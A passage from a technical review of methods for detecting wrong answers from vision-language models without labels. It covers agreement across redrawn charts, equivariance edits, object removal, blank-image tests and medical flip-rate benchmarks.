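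Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. BLIP, an early vision-language model, was tested on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge. When its answers were ranked by its own confidence, BLIP could answer 25% of the questions at a risk of 20%. Among questions where all five new questions got the original answer, it could answer 44% at the same risk.

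The 44% is a share of the questions with five agreeing answers, which were only about 40% of the total, so it amounts to about 18% of all questions. At this level of risk, BLIP could have answered more questions using its confidence alone than using confidence and agreement together. An overseer without access to the model's confidence could have accepted every answer in the stable group, but roughly 40% of those answers were wrong.

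Agreement helped less on AdVQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool VQA models. At a risk of 40%, BLIP's coverage was 51% for all questions and 53% for the most stable group. At a risk of 30%, coverage was lower for the most stable group (4%) than for all questions (9%).

### VL-Uncertainty

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, changed the image and the question together. They blurred the image to five degrees, paired each copy with a different rewording of the question and collected one answer per pair. A language model grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups, as Rosenfeld and colleagues later did with altered photographs. Zhang and colleagues flagged the original answer as a probable error if the entropy was above 1. If the logarithm is to base 2, this happens only when the five answers fall into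 at least three groups, because a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97.

VL-Uncertainty compares its method with semantic entropy, which uses the same calculation but gets its answers by repeatedly asking the unchanged question with some randomness. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, VL-Uncertainty correctly classified 82% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers as right or wrong, compared with 72% for semantic entropy. On school science questions, the gain was under three percentage points for nine of the ten models tested. These percentages also depend on how often the model is wrong. If 80% of its answers are wrong, a method that flags every answer scores 80%.

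The result depended on which language model wrote the rewordings. The 82% fell to 73% with a larger model and to 51% with a much smaller one. Zhang and colleagues compared these options on the same questions and answering model that gave the 82%, so that figure is probably optimistic. An overseer without labels couldn't have tuned the method this way.

Later tests showed less benefit. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 11 model-dataset pairs in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, and VL-Uncertainty had the higher AUROC in only three.

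### Charts that share one exact answer

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* uses charts because they can be redrawn without changing the correct answer. A program draws each chart from a table of numbers. It can vary the colours, fonts, proportions or plotting software, and it can calculate the exact answer from the table, so the researchers can measure agreement and correctness separately.

They tested three small open models on 1,050 questions about seven kinds of chart, including bar, line, pie and scatter charts. Each chart had eight versions. The models ran without randomness, so any change in an answer came from the redrawing. For K versions with answers y₁, …, y_K, the agreement score is

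agreement = (1/K) Σ 1[yᵢ = m],

where m is the most common answer and 1[yᵢ = m] is 1 if answer i matches it and 0 if not. For numerical answers, the score is the share within 5% of the median.

With few versions, this score is too high on average. Suppose a model would give one answer on 50% of all possible redrawings and three others on 20%, 20% and 10%. Its true agreement is 0.5. With only two redrawings, the score is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. They match with probability 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34, so the average score is

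0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67.

With eight redrawings, the average is about 0.54. The error arises because the score uses whichever answer happens to be most common. An overseer can avoid it by using the share of pairs of answers that match, which averages 0.34 in this example for any number of redrawings. This pair score ranked the models' answers about as well as the agreement score did.

More redrawings also improved the ranking. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.70 with two redrawings to 0.80 with four and 0.85 with eight.

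### The 1/L threshold

The paper also works out when agreement would guarantee that the most common answer is right. Let p be the share of all possible redrawings on which the model gives the correct answer, and b the share on which it gives its most common wrong answer. Then

L = (1 − p)/b

measures how widely the wrong answers are spread. If they are all the same, L is 1. If they are divided equally among three alternatives, L is 3.

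If the most common answer is wrong, agreement equals b, which is (1 − p)/L. Because p can't be negative, b can't be more than 1/L. So if agreement is above 1/L, the most common answer must be right. If agreement is 1/L or lower, that answer could be right or wrong.

If a model gives the right answer on 40% of redrawings and each of three wrong answers on 20%, L is 0.6/0.2 = 3. The threshold is then one third, so 40% agreement is enough. If the model instead gives the right answer on 40% of redrawings and the same wrong answer on the other 60%, L is 0.6/0.6 = 1. No level of agreement is then enough, because it would have to exceed 100%. A model whose errors are all the same could give the same wrong answer on every redrawing.

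Agreement can therefore never guarantee that an answer to a yes/no question is correct, because there is only one wrong answer. With four options, L is at most 3, so the threshold is at least one third.

The researchers measured L in cases where the most common answer was wrong, excluding questions with numerical answers. The median was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, which gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.67. But these thresholds aren't safe when L is below the median. In 27–31% of cases L was exactly 1, so no threshold would have been safe.

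An overseer using the model can't calculate L, and so can't choose the threshold, because p depends on which answer is correct. In the first case, the answers split 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. If the leading answer is right, L is 3 and the threshold is one third, which 40% exceeds. If one of the others is right, the wrong answers make up 80% and the most common of them 40%, so L is 2 and the threshold is one half.

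The paper's solution is to measure L on charts with known answers and apply the resulting threshold to other charts. This assumes that the model's errors are spread equally widely on both sets of charts. Even within the study, errors varied by type of chart. Scatter charts made up a seventh of the questions but 70% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B's most common answer was wrong. The guarantee also applies to the true shares over all possible redrawings, and eight redrawings give only an estimate of those shares.

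### How often agreeing answers were correct

Agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, but an overseer can still ask how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct. The table shows this for the chart questions. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions with that agreement score, and the second is the percentage of those questions that the model got right.

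| Agreement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 41 / 91 | 36 / 86 | 27 / 92 |
| 7 of 8 | 20 / 81 | 17 / 80 | 18 / 86 |
| 6 of 8 | 11 / 58 | 13 / 54 | 13 / 68 |
| 5 of 8 | 10 / 47 | 14 / 38 | 14 / 44 |
| 4 of 8 or fewer | 18 / 1 | 20 / 0 | 28 / 1 |

Accepting only Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unanimous answers would have cut the error rate from 35% to 9% but left 59% of the questions without an accepted answer.

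The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because the study counts a question as correctly answered only if more than half of the eight answers are right. When no answer has a majority, the question counts as wrong almost automatically, even if the most common answer is right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most common answer was right for 70% of questions, but only 65% count as correct in the table.

That 70% compares with 64% for a single drawing. Taking the most common answer across redrawings raised accuracy by about six points for each model, but training a model on those answers lowered its accuracy. Asking about the same drawing eight times with some randomness and taking the most common answer hardly improved accuracy.

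### Agreement and token probability

The obvious alternative to agreement is token probability, the average log-probability the model assigns to the words or parts of words in its answer. It requires no extra queries. The table compares the AUROCs on the chart questions. Resampling means asking about the same drawing eight times with some randomness and calculating the agreement among the answers.

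| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across redrawings | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Token probability | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Resampling | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Redrawing beat resampling for all three models and token probability for two. For the third, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the difference between redrawing and token probability was not significant. Counting answers without a majority as wrong probably favours agreement over token probability, because many low-agreement questions then automatically count as errors.

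Which score predicted correctness better also depended on the type of chart. On charts with a logarithmic axis, agreement had an AUROC of 0.97 and token probability 0.84. On scatter charts, where many errors recurred in most redrawings, token probability did better (0.90 against 0.80). Combining the two scores raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10 over token probability alone for every model, but the researchers needed correct labels to fit the combination.

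Agreement also did slightly better than semantic entropy in Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment with 900 chart questions. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy had 0.76 on a third of the questions.

### One style change mattered most

The plotting library, the software that draws the chart, affected the model's answers more than any other style change. When two versions of a chart came from different libraries, the answers differed in 46% of cases, compared with 36% when they came from the same one. The next largest gap was 4 percentage points, for the labels on bars. Most of the other changes, including those to colour and font, had no measurable effect.

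A software fault showed how much the results depend on switching between the two charting libraries. In an earlier version of the study, one library failed and the program silently drew every chart with the other. Token probability then appeared to predict correctness better than agreement did for all three models. After the researchers fixed the fault, agreement did better for two of them. An overseer who tests a model with dozens of colour schemes but only one library may therefore find high agreement and learn little about whether the answers are correct.

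Switching plotting libraries is also a less cosmetic change than switching colours. Two libraries may place labels or space the axis differently, which could make a value easier or harder to read without changing the correct answer.

All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers tested them only on charts drawn by their own program, not on charts from real documents. The method also does not work for most photographs, because no program can redraw them from data.

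### Confidence scores on photographs

Huy and colleagues compared several confidence scores on questions about photographs. Their own method, visual semantic entropy, adds faint noise to the image ten times, keeps the question fixed and measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. The table shows the average AUROC for five models on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge.

| Score | Average AUROC |
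|---|---|
| Visual semantic entropy (noise added to the image) | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy (same image and question) | 0.72 |
| VL-Uncertainty (blurred image and reworded question) | 0.71 |
| Khan and Fu's method (reworded question) | 0.70 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.64 |
| Average token probability | 0.58 |

The best score here comes from the researchers' own method, but as in the chart study, changing the image gave a better ranking than only resampling the answers. In one example, a model called a bag a "pouch" every time it saw the original picture, but also answered "bag" and "pocket" when the picture had added noise.

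Changing the question as well as the image may obscure this signal. Huy and colleagues combined several rewordings with several noisy copies of each image and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an average of 54% of the answers in a group came from a single rewording, but only 39% came from a single copy of the image. The answers depended more on the wording than on the noise. A low score on such a combined test may mainly reflect the model's sensitivity to wording, even when the picture is clear.

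All the scores did worse on ViLP, whose images contradict what the question leads people to expect. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was 0.52 for Khan and Fu's method and 0.54 for semantic entropy, both close to chance. Visual semantic entropy had the highest, at 0.65.

The reported AUROC of token probability varies widely. It averaged 0.58 on A-OKVQA but was between 0.77 and 0.88 on the charts. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) reports 0.80 to 0.98 for small models, compared with 0.56 to 0.69 for the models' stated confidence. That study averaged the probability over the answer alone, excluding the rest of the reply. This choice may explain part of the difference, because a long sentence can contain many predictable words around one uncertain one. The type of question also matters. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.87 on charts for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level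 Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports only 0.69 for the same model on radiology questions.

### Newer models and the length of the answer

In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on photographs taken by blind people. They measured how well the scores separate unclear inputs, such as blurred pictures or vague questions, from clear ones. This differs from finding wrong answers, because a model may answer a clear question wrongly or guess correctly from a blurred picture.

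For Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 on unclear images, 0.83 on unclear questions and 0.75 when the problem was how the image and question fitted together. VL-Uncertainty did worse than semantic entropy in all three cases when both used the same sampling settings.

Answer length, a much simpler score, sometimes did even better. For Gemma 4 12B, length alone separated unclear images from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of questions about unclear images but only 3% of those about clear ones, and its refusals tended to differ in length from its answers. When the researchers controlled for length, the AUROC of the best score based on repeated answers fell to 0.67. An overseer could have noticed most of the unclear images by reading the refusals.

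Wang and colleagues also took computer-generated scenes that a model had described correctly, degraded the image or altered the question, and checked whether the scores identified the answers that became wrong. The median AUROC across all the models, scores and alterations was 0.69. Given one answer that had become wrong and one that had stayed right, a typical score would therefore rank them in the wrong order almost a third of the time.

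## Which errors leave the answers consistent, and which edits expose them?

Redrawing a chart can't expose a mistake that the model makes on every version of it. An equivariance check, in which the correct answer has to change, sometimes can. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban work out which mistakes each edit exposes.

### When a misreading escapes an edit

Suppose a bar in a chart is 40 units high and a model reads it as 50. A tester who doesn't know the true height can still work out how an edit to the data should change the answer. Doubling every value and redrawing the chart should change the answer from 50 to 100, and adding 20 to every value instead should change it to 70. The table shows the results for two models that both read 40 as 50, one because it adds 10 to every value it reads and the other because it multiplies every value by 1.25.

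| Edit | Expected answer | Model that adds 10 | Model that multiplies by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the same data | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Double the data | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Add 20 to the data | 70 | 70 | 75 |

Redrawing exposes neither model. Doubling exposes only the model that adds, and adding 20 exposes only the model that multiplies.

In general, let a be the correct answer, e(a) the answer the model gives, and φ(a) the correct answer after the edit. On the edited chart, the model answers e(φ(a)). The tester starts from the model's first answer and expects φ(e(a)). The error escapes exactly when

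e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)),

so that misreading and then transforming gives the same result as transforming and then misreading. In an invariance check, φ(a) = a. Both sides are then e(a), and every error of this kind escapes. Adding more invariance checks to a set of tests therefore doesn't help against these errors, while adding an equivariance check may.

This reasoning covers only systematic errors, which depend on the correct answer and not on how the chart looks. They are the extreme case of the 1/L threshold, where L is 1 and no level of agreement is high enough. Invariance checks can still catch errors that vary between drawings.

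### Why scaling and adding are enough together

A model that misreads an axis can report a true value a as e(a) = αa + β, where α scales every value and β shifts it. A model that reads the axis perfectly has α = 1 and β = 0. Two edits together expose any other combination of α and β.

The first edit multiplies the data by a number c other than 1. The model answers αca + β, and the tester expects c(αa + β). The difference is

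(αca + β) − (αca + cβ) = β(1 − c),

which is zero only if β = 0. The second edit adds a number δ other than 0. The model answers α(a + δ) + β, and the tester expects αa + β + δ. The difference is

(αa + αδ + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1),

which is zero only if α = 1. A model that passes both checks must therefore read the value correctly. Neither difference depends on a, so one bar is enough.

The model that doubled every height in the bar chart has α = 2 and β = 0. It could pass all the earlier tests, but adding 20 to the data exposes it. When a bar rises from 40 to 60, the model's answer rises from 80 to 120, but a consistent answer would rise only to 100. The proof also covers a model that gives the same number for every bar. A model that always answers "50" fails when the data double, and one that always answers "0" fails when the tester adds 20.

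The tester should double the data and add a constant in separate edits, because combining them can hide an error. Suppose a model reads every value a as 1.25a + 5, so it reads a bar of 40 as 55. If one edit doubles the data and adds 20, the bar becomes 100 and the model reads 130, which matches the expected 2 × 55 + 20. Doubling alone would expose the error, because the model would read 80 as 105 instead of the expected 110.

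Both edits can miss small errors, because a practical test has to allow some imprecision. Khanbayov and Kurban allow 5%. A model that adds 1 to every value reads 40 as 41 and, when the data is doubled, reads 80 as 81, which is within 5% of the expected 82. Dividing the data by ten would expose the error, because the model would read 4 as 5 instead of the expected 4.1.

### Confused labels

A model can also read the heights correctly but mix up the names. Suppose a chart has bars for north, east, south and west, and north is the tallest. The model always reads "north" as "south" and "south" as "north", so it says that south is the tallest. If the tester swaps these two labels, the tallest bar is now labeled "south", and the model calls it "north". The tester expects the swap to change the answer from "south" to "north", so the answers look consistent and the test misses the confusion, even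 though the swap seems designed to find it.

Cyclic relabelling changes every label at once: north becomes east, east becomes south, south becomes west and west becomes north. Suppose the tallest bar is labelled "north" and the model answers "south" because it confuses the two. After relabelling, the tester expects "west", but the bar is now labelled "east", which the model reads correctly, so the error shows. Cyclic relabelling still misses any error that is equivalent to applying the cycle one or more times. If the model also confused east with west, its errors would be equivalent to applying the cycle twice, and it would answer "west", as expected.

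With m labels, there are m! ways to match the true labels to the model's answers. Swapping two labels fails to expose 2(m − 2)! of these, and cycling all m labels fails to expose m. Both counts include the error-free match. With three labels, the swap misses 2 and the cycle misses 3. With four, both miss 4, and with six, the swap misses 48 and the cycle misses 6. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend cyclic relabelling for charts with at least five categories.

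With three or more labels, swaps of enough different pairs catch every consistent confusion of labels. In the example, swapping north with east exposes the error, because the model now answers "east" when its first answer, "south", should not have changed. The paper's abstract states that no set of swaps can catch every confusion, but that is true only if every swap exchanges the same two labels, as the paper's formal result specifies.

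An overseer can also choose the edit after seeing the model's answer. If the model says "south", the overseer can leave that label in place and rotate all the others. If the answer was right, it should stay "south". If another bar was the tallest, that bar now has a new label, so a model that gives each label a different name can't call it "south" both times. A model that says "south" whatever the chart shows would pass this check but fail the full cycle.

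Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two kinds of relabelling on 150 charts with six categories. The swap exposed 8 label errors (5.3%) and the cycle exposed 66 (44.0%). This eightfold gain matches the ratio 48/6 only by coincidence, though they present it as a match for the theory. The swap misses 48 possible errors and the cycle misses 6, but the ratio of these numbers doesn't predict how many more errors the cycle will catch. If all 719 possible confusions of six labels were equally common, the swap would catch 93% of them and the cycle 99%. If the model confused only one pair of labels, the swap would catch 8 of the 15 possible pairs and the cycle all 15. Neither calculation gives close to an eightfold gain.

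The experiment is still good evidence for using the cycle. Of the 62 charts where only one of the two edits exposed the error, the cycle exposed it on 60. But the cycle missed more than half of all the errors, and it should miss very few consistent confusions, so many of the errors may have a different cause. For example, a model that compares two heights wrongly and picks the second-tallest bar passes every relabelling, because the name of that bar changes as expected.

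### What the edits caught

The main experiment used the 900 chart questions from earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 answers that were stable across redrawings but wrong (16% of its stable answers). The table shows how many of the 97 each edit exposed. Some edits apply only to certain questions, so the totals differ.

| Edit | Stable wrong answers exposed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the data | 57 of 64 (89%) |
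| Add to the data | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Delete the largest item | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Change the axis range (correct answer stays the same) | 13 of 97 (13%) |

The two numerical edits were far better at exposing errors than the other edits, as the theory suggests. The label swap was no better than changing the axis range, which is an invariance check. That check should have exposed no errors if they were all fully systematic, but it exposed some, so not all of them were.

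The numerical results only partly fit the proof. Only the multiplication edit should expose an error that just adds to the correct value, and only the addition edit should expose one that just multiplies it. If the two edits covered the same 64 answers, at least 41 failed both, so the model must often have made errors that both add and multiply, or misread the edited chart in a new way. Adding to the data also made the charts easier, raising the accuracy of the three models tested by 4 to 8 points, so some errors may have been exposed only because the model read the edited chart correctly.

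Khanbayov and Kurban combine the edits by scoring each answer on the share of edits it passes, including the axis-range check, and flagging it if the score is below 0.5. This caught 53.6% of the 97 stable errors, and they report that it also flagged 14% of correct answers. At the same false-alarm rate, token probability caught 25.8% of the stable errors.

This scoring rule misses some errors that the edits expose. The model that doubles every height would pass the axis-range check and the multiplication edit and fail only the addition edit, so the rule would accept its answer with a score of two-thirds. In the experiment, 28 of the 97 errors (28.9%) passed every edit. The other 69 failed at least one, but the rule flagged only 52 of them.

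Flagging every answer that fails any edit would have caught all 69, or 71%. This rule needs no correct labels, yet it reaches the 71.1% that Khanbayov and Kurban give as an upper limit requiring them. It is the same as raising the threshold to 0.70, because no question had more than three edits. On two of the three batches of charts, that threshold caught 69% of the stable errors, with a false-alarm rate of 13.8%.

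On the same two batches, the false-alarm rate at the original threshold of 0.5 was only 4.0%. For the overall rate to be 14%, about a third of the model's correct answers in the third batch would have to trigger false alarms, which seems unlikely because the other results were similar across batches. The 14% probably belongs to the stricter rule. If so, the method is better than its headline result suggests, catching about 54% of stable errors at a false-alarm rate near 4%, or about 71% at a rate near 14%.

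The paper also contradicts itself about how well the equivariance score ranks answers in general. According to the text, agreement across redrawings has a higher AUROC, but the results table gives 0.881 for equivariance and 0.788 for agreement. The gain reported in the text from combining the two scores fits the table. In the table, equivariance also does better on a measure of the error rate at different levels of coverage. The sentence in the text is probably left over from an earlier draft, but someone would have to recalculate the scores from the raw outputs to be sure.

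The success rate also depends heavily on the chart type and the model. The method caught all 37 stable errors on pie charts but only one of 30 on grouped bar charts, where the model probably confused labels. Excluding pie charts, it caught about 23% of stable errors. Swapping labels exposed 6.5% of the relevant stable errors for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 52.5% for InternVL2-8B, which seems to confuse labels in a way that swaps can detect.

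To avoid studying only stable errors, Khanbayov and Kurban sorted 200 wrong answers from all three models by hand. They classified 151 as errors of the form αa + β and 49 as confused labels. The edits exposed 92% of the first group and 30% of the second. But any single wrong number can be written as αa + β. A model that reads 40 as 50, for example, may have added 10 or multiplied by 1.25. So the classification doesn't show that the model would make the same error on another bar.

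A tester needs the data behind a chart to edit it, and can usually calculate the answer directly from that data. Editing charts is therefore most useful for learning in advance which errors a model tends to make. Charts in real documents often come without their data, so Khanbayov and Kurban had another model extract the numbers, which worked for 218 of 230 charts. They redrew each chart from these numbers, then doubled the numbers. GPT-4o failed to double its answer in 47.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 22.0%. Only 38.7% of GPT-4o's original answers were wrong, so at least 8.8% of its answers were correct but failed the check.

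### Mirrored photographs

Some edits to a photograph change the correct answer in an exact way. Mirroring it swaps left and right, and rotating it 180 degrees also swaps top and bottom. In *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) define such a check by the change to the input, the matching change to the answer, and the questions for which that change is correct. For example, they exclude questions about text from the mirroring check.

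Mirroring a photograph exposes a model that favours one side. When Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal record of where each part of a photograph lay from left to right, some of its answers fell back on "left" (*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*). If a model answers "left" for both a photograph and its mirror image, one of the answers must be wrong, and an overseer can tell this without seeing the photograph.

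A model that always reverses left and right would pass the mirroring test, because its answers still swap when the image is mirrored. Left and right are the only possible answers, so an edit can't expose the error by bringing in a third. The overseer could expose it with a single photograph for which the answer is known.

### Removing an object

In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) used an image generator to remove objects from photographs and fill in the background. In one set of edits, they removed objects irrelevant to the question, so the answer should stay the same. In the other, they removed one of the objects to be counted, so the count should fall by one.

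To make sure that the correct answer changed as intended, they used only questions on which all ten annotators had given the same answer, and removed only objects that covered less than 10% of the image. For counting questions, the annotators' answer also had to match existing records of the objects in the photograph, and the removed object couldn't overlap another of the same kind.

The three models changed 6.5–17.9% of their answers when an irrelevant object was removed from the image. On the counting questions, when one of the counted objects was removed, they failed to lower their count by exactly one in 78–81% of cases. For the most accurate model, the count went from right to wrong in 32% of cases, went from wrong to right in 25%, and was wrong both times in 21%. An overseer without labels would see the same kind of contradiction in all three situations.

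Some of these failures may come from flaws in the edits. Three people checked a sample of the photographs with irrelevant objects removed, mostly those where a model had changed its answer. In 91% of cases, all three agreed that the original answer was still correct. Agarwal and colleagues report no such check for the counting edits, where a leftover shadow or a badly filled gap could affect the count.

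A model that always counts one too many passes a test that removes one object, because its count still drops by one. The overseer could catch this model by pasting two copies of the photograph side by side, which should double the count. If there are three dogs, the model would count four in the original and seven in the pair, instead of eight, which is double its first answer. This edit needs no image generator and no record of where the dogs are, although a dog cut off at the edge could still cause confusion.

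### Giving a photograph a new answer

Modern image generators can make many more kinds of change, but most of these changes replace the correct answer with one that doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model says that a door is red, and the overseer has a generator paint the door blue. The new answer should be "blue" whatever colour the door was before. If the model says "blue", it has identified the new colour correctly, but it could still have mistaken an orange door for a red one in the original image.

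Many of these tests also need the original answer to design the edit. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes a program that receives a multiple-choice question with its correct answer and picks a wrong option that one small edit could make true. Its instructions require the new answer to be unambiguously right and the old one unambiguously wrong. The editing step succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 samples (87%).

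Tests of this kind can still show that a model isn't following the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) replaced the object a question asked about with something unrelated, and six open models still said the original object was there in 27–63% of cases.

The strongest models of 2026 do much better on a similar test. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 687 pairs of images in which a small edit changes the answer to the same question. Most pairs are computer-generated puzzles, and 172 are edited images from an existing mathematics benchmark. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer to both images, as a percentage of the pairs where it got at least one right. It also shows the percentage of all pairs on which both answers were right.

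| Model | Same answer to both images | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.9 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.0 | 9.2 |

An overseer who knows only that the answer must change between two images can catch a repeated answer but not a change to a wrong one. Kimi K2.6 almost never gave the same answer to both images, but it got both right in only 42% of pairs. A model may also change its answer when the relevant evidence is the same. When Zhu and colleagues edited an irrelevant part of the image, GPT-5-mini changed 40% of its answers and Qwen3.6-Plus changed 2%.

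The overseer should show the two images in separate conversations. When Qwen3.6-Plus saw the second image in the same conversation as the first, it repeated its earlier answer in 39% of cases, compared with 7% in separate conversations.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether an edit should change the answer. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ask a model to explain its answer, then edit the features it mentions. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still say "car" after the headlights disappear. Its new explanation may mention that they are missing but should no longer give them as a reason. A language model reads a description of the edit and judges whether the new answer and explanation fit.

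A program first checks each edit by measuring how much of the picture changed inside and outside the intended area. It allows almost 30% of the outside area to change, which could include other things that matter to the answer. Two people reviewed 128 edits and agreed in 111 cases on whether the edit was valid. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave both a fitting answer and a fitting explanation about 60% of the time, but this fell to 54% when a different language model chose the features and judged the replies.

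## Can a model be consistent without using the image?

In a blank-image test, the overseer asks the question again with no image, or with a plain grey, white or black one, and checks whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the answer may come from the model's language prior, meaning what it would consider likely from the question's wording and general knowledge, regardless of the image.

A model that relies on its language prior can pass most consistency tests. When asked what colour the banana in a photograph is, it answers "yellow" without using the photograph. It gives the same answer when the overseer rewords the question or dims the picture, it answers "no" when asked whether the banana is green, and it may well describe a yellow banana. If the banana is green, these answers are all wrong but consistent with each other.

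### How early datasets rewarded guessing

People who write questions about a picture tend to ask about things they can see in it, so "yes" was the more common answer to yes/no questions in the first large VQA dataset. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models trained on this dataset could answer correctly from the question alone. The second version, VQA v2, therefore paired questions with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both, so it gets at most one right.

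VQA-CP, from 2018, rearranged the questions so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to questions about sports in training but not in testing. Both datasets lower the score of a model that guesses, but they don't help an overseer who has a single image and no answer key.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

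Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number plate for a car that didn't exist. When asked to diagnose from missing scans and skin photographs, it reported disease more often than normal findings.

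The researchers also gave four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. This figure includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 75% on yes/no questions with images, random guessing would keep two-thirds of that accuracy. Counts elsewhere in the paper imply that, on three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47–55% of its accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 71–75%.

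Asadi and colleagues then trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had trained on the benchmark's questions, so the result is stronger evidence of patterns in those questions than of anyone's skill at reading X-rays.

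Telling a model that the image is missing may also change how it answers. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on three benchmarks when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if an image were there. An overseer running a blank-image test should therefore not mention that the image is missing.

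To compare models on vision alone, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only 23–26% of the questions. On the remaining questions from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered incorrectly without the image, so it would score lower than guessing if it continued to rely on its prior.

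Some benchmarks depend on the image much more than others. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on nine benchmarks in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*. Without images, the models lost 98% of their accuracy at describing a marked region of a photograph, but only 8% on MMMU's college-level questions (from 46.5% to 42.7%). Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the largest models lost a slightly smaller share of their accuracy than the smallest (68–70% against 73–74%), perhaps because larger models can answer more from general knowledge.

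### PSF-Med: fewer flips, less use of the image

*PSF-Med* tests how medical models respond to reworded questions and whether they use the image. It contains 19,748 questions about chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and one in Spain (PadChest), with about 92,000 rewordings written by GPT-4. Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan measured the flip rates of six medical models on its yes/no questions.

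| Model | Flip rate, PadChest (%) | Flip rate, MIMIC-CXR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2 | 35.9 |
| RadFM | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4 | 15.6 |
| CheXagent | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 26.8 | 9.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.9 | 8.1 |

Flip rates were 6–8% when a rewording only replaced a word with a synonym, 10–15% when it changed the sentence structure, and 25–35% when it changed how the question asked whether a finding was present, for example from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" Any flip rate also depends on the number of rewordings. MedGemma-4B flipped on 12.4% of questions with three rewordings and 18.2% of those with five.

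Some of these flips may not be errors. Software filtered the rewordings by similarity of meaning, and people checked only a small sample when setting the threshold. One rewording replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". In pneumothorax, air collects around the lung, whereas in atelectasis, part of the lung itself loses its air. A model that confused the two everyday phrases could change its answer without misreading the X-ray.

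Sadanandan and Behzadan then took questions about whether a finding was present in MIMIC-CXR X-rays and replaced the X-rays with blank images or with X-rays of other patients. The table gives percentages. The blank-image flip rates come from a separate breakdown, whose other figures differ slightly from those in the table.

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with blank image | Same answer with blank image | Answer changed by another patient's X-ray |
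|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4 | 15.2 | 85.0 | 19.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2 | 44.3 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 26.4 |

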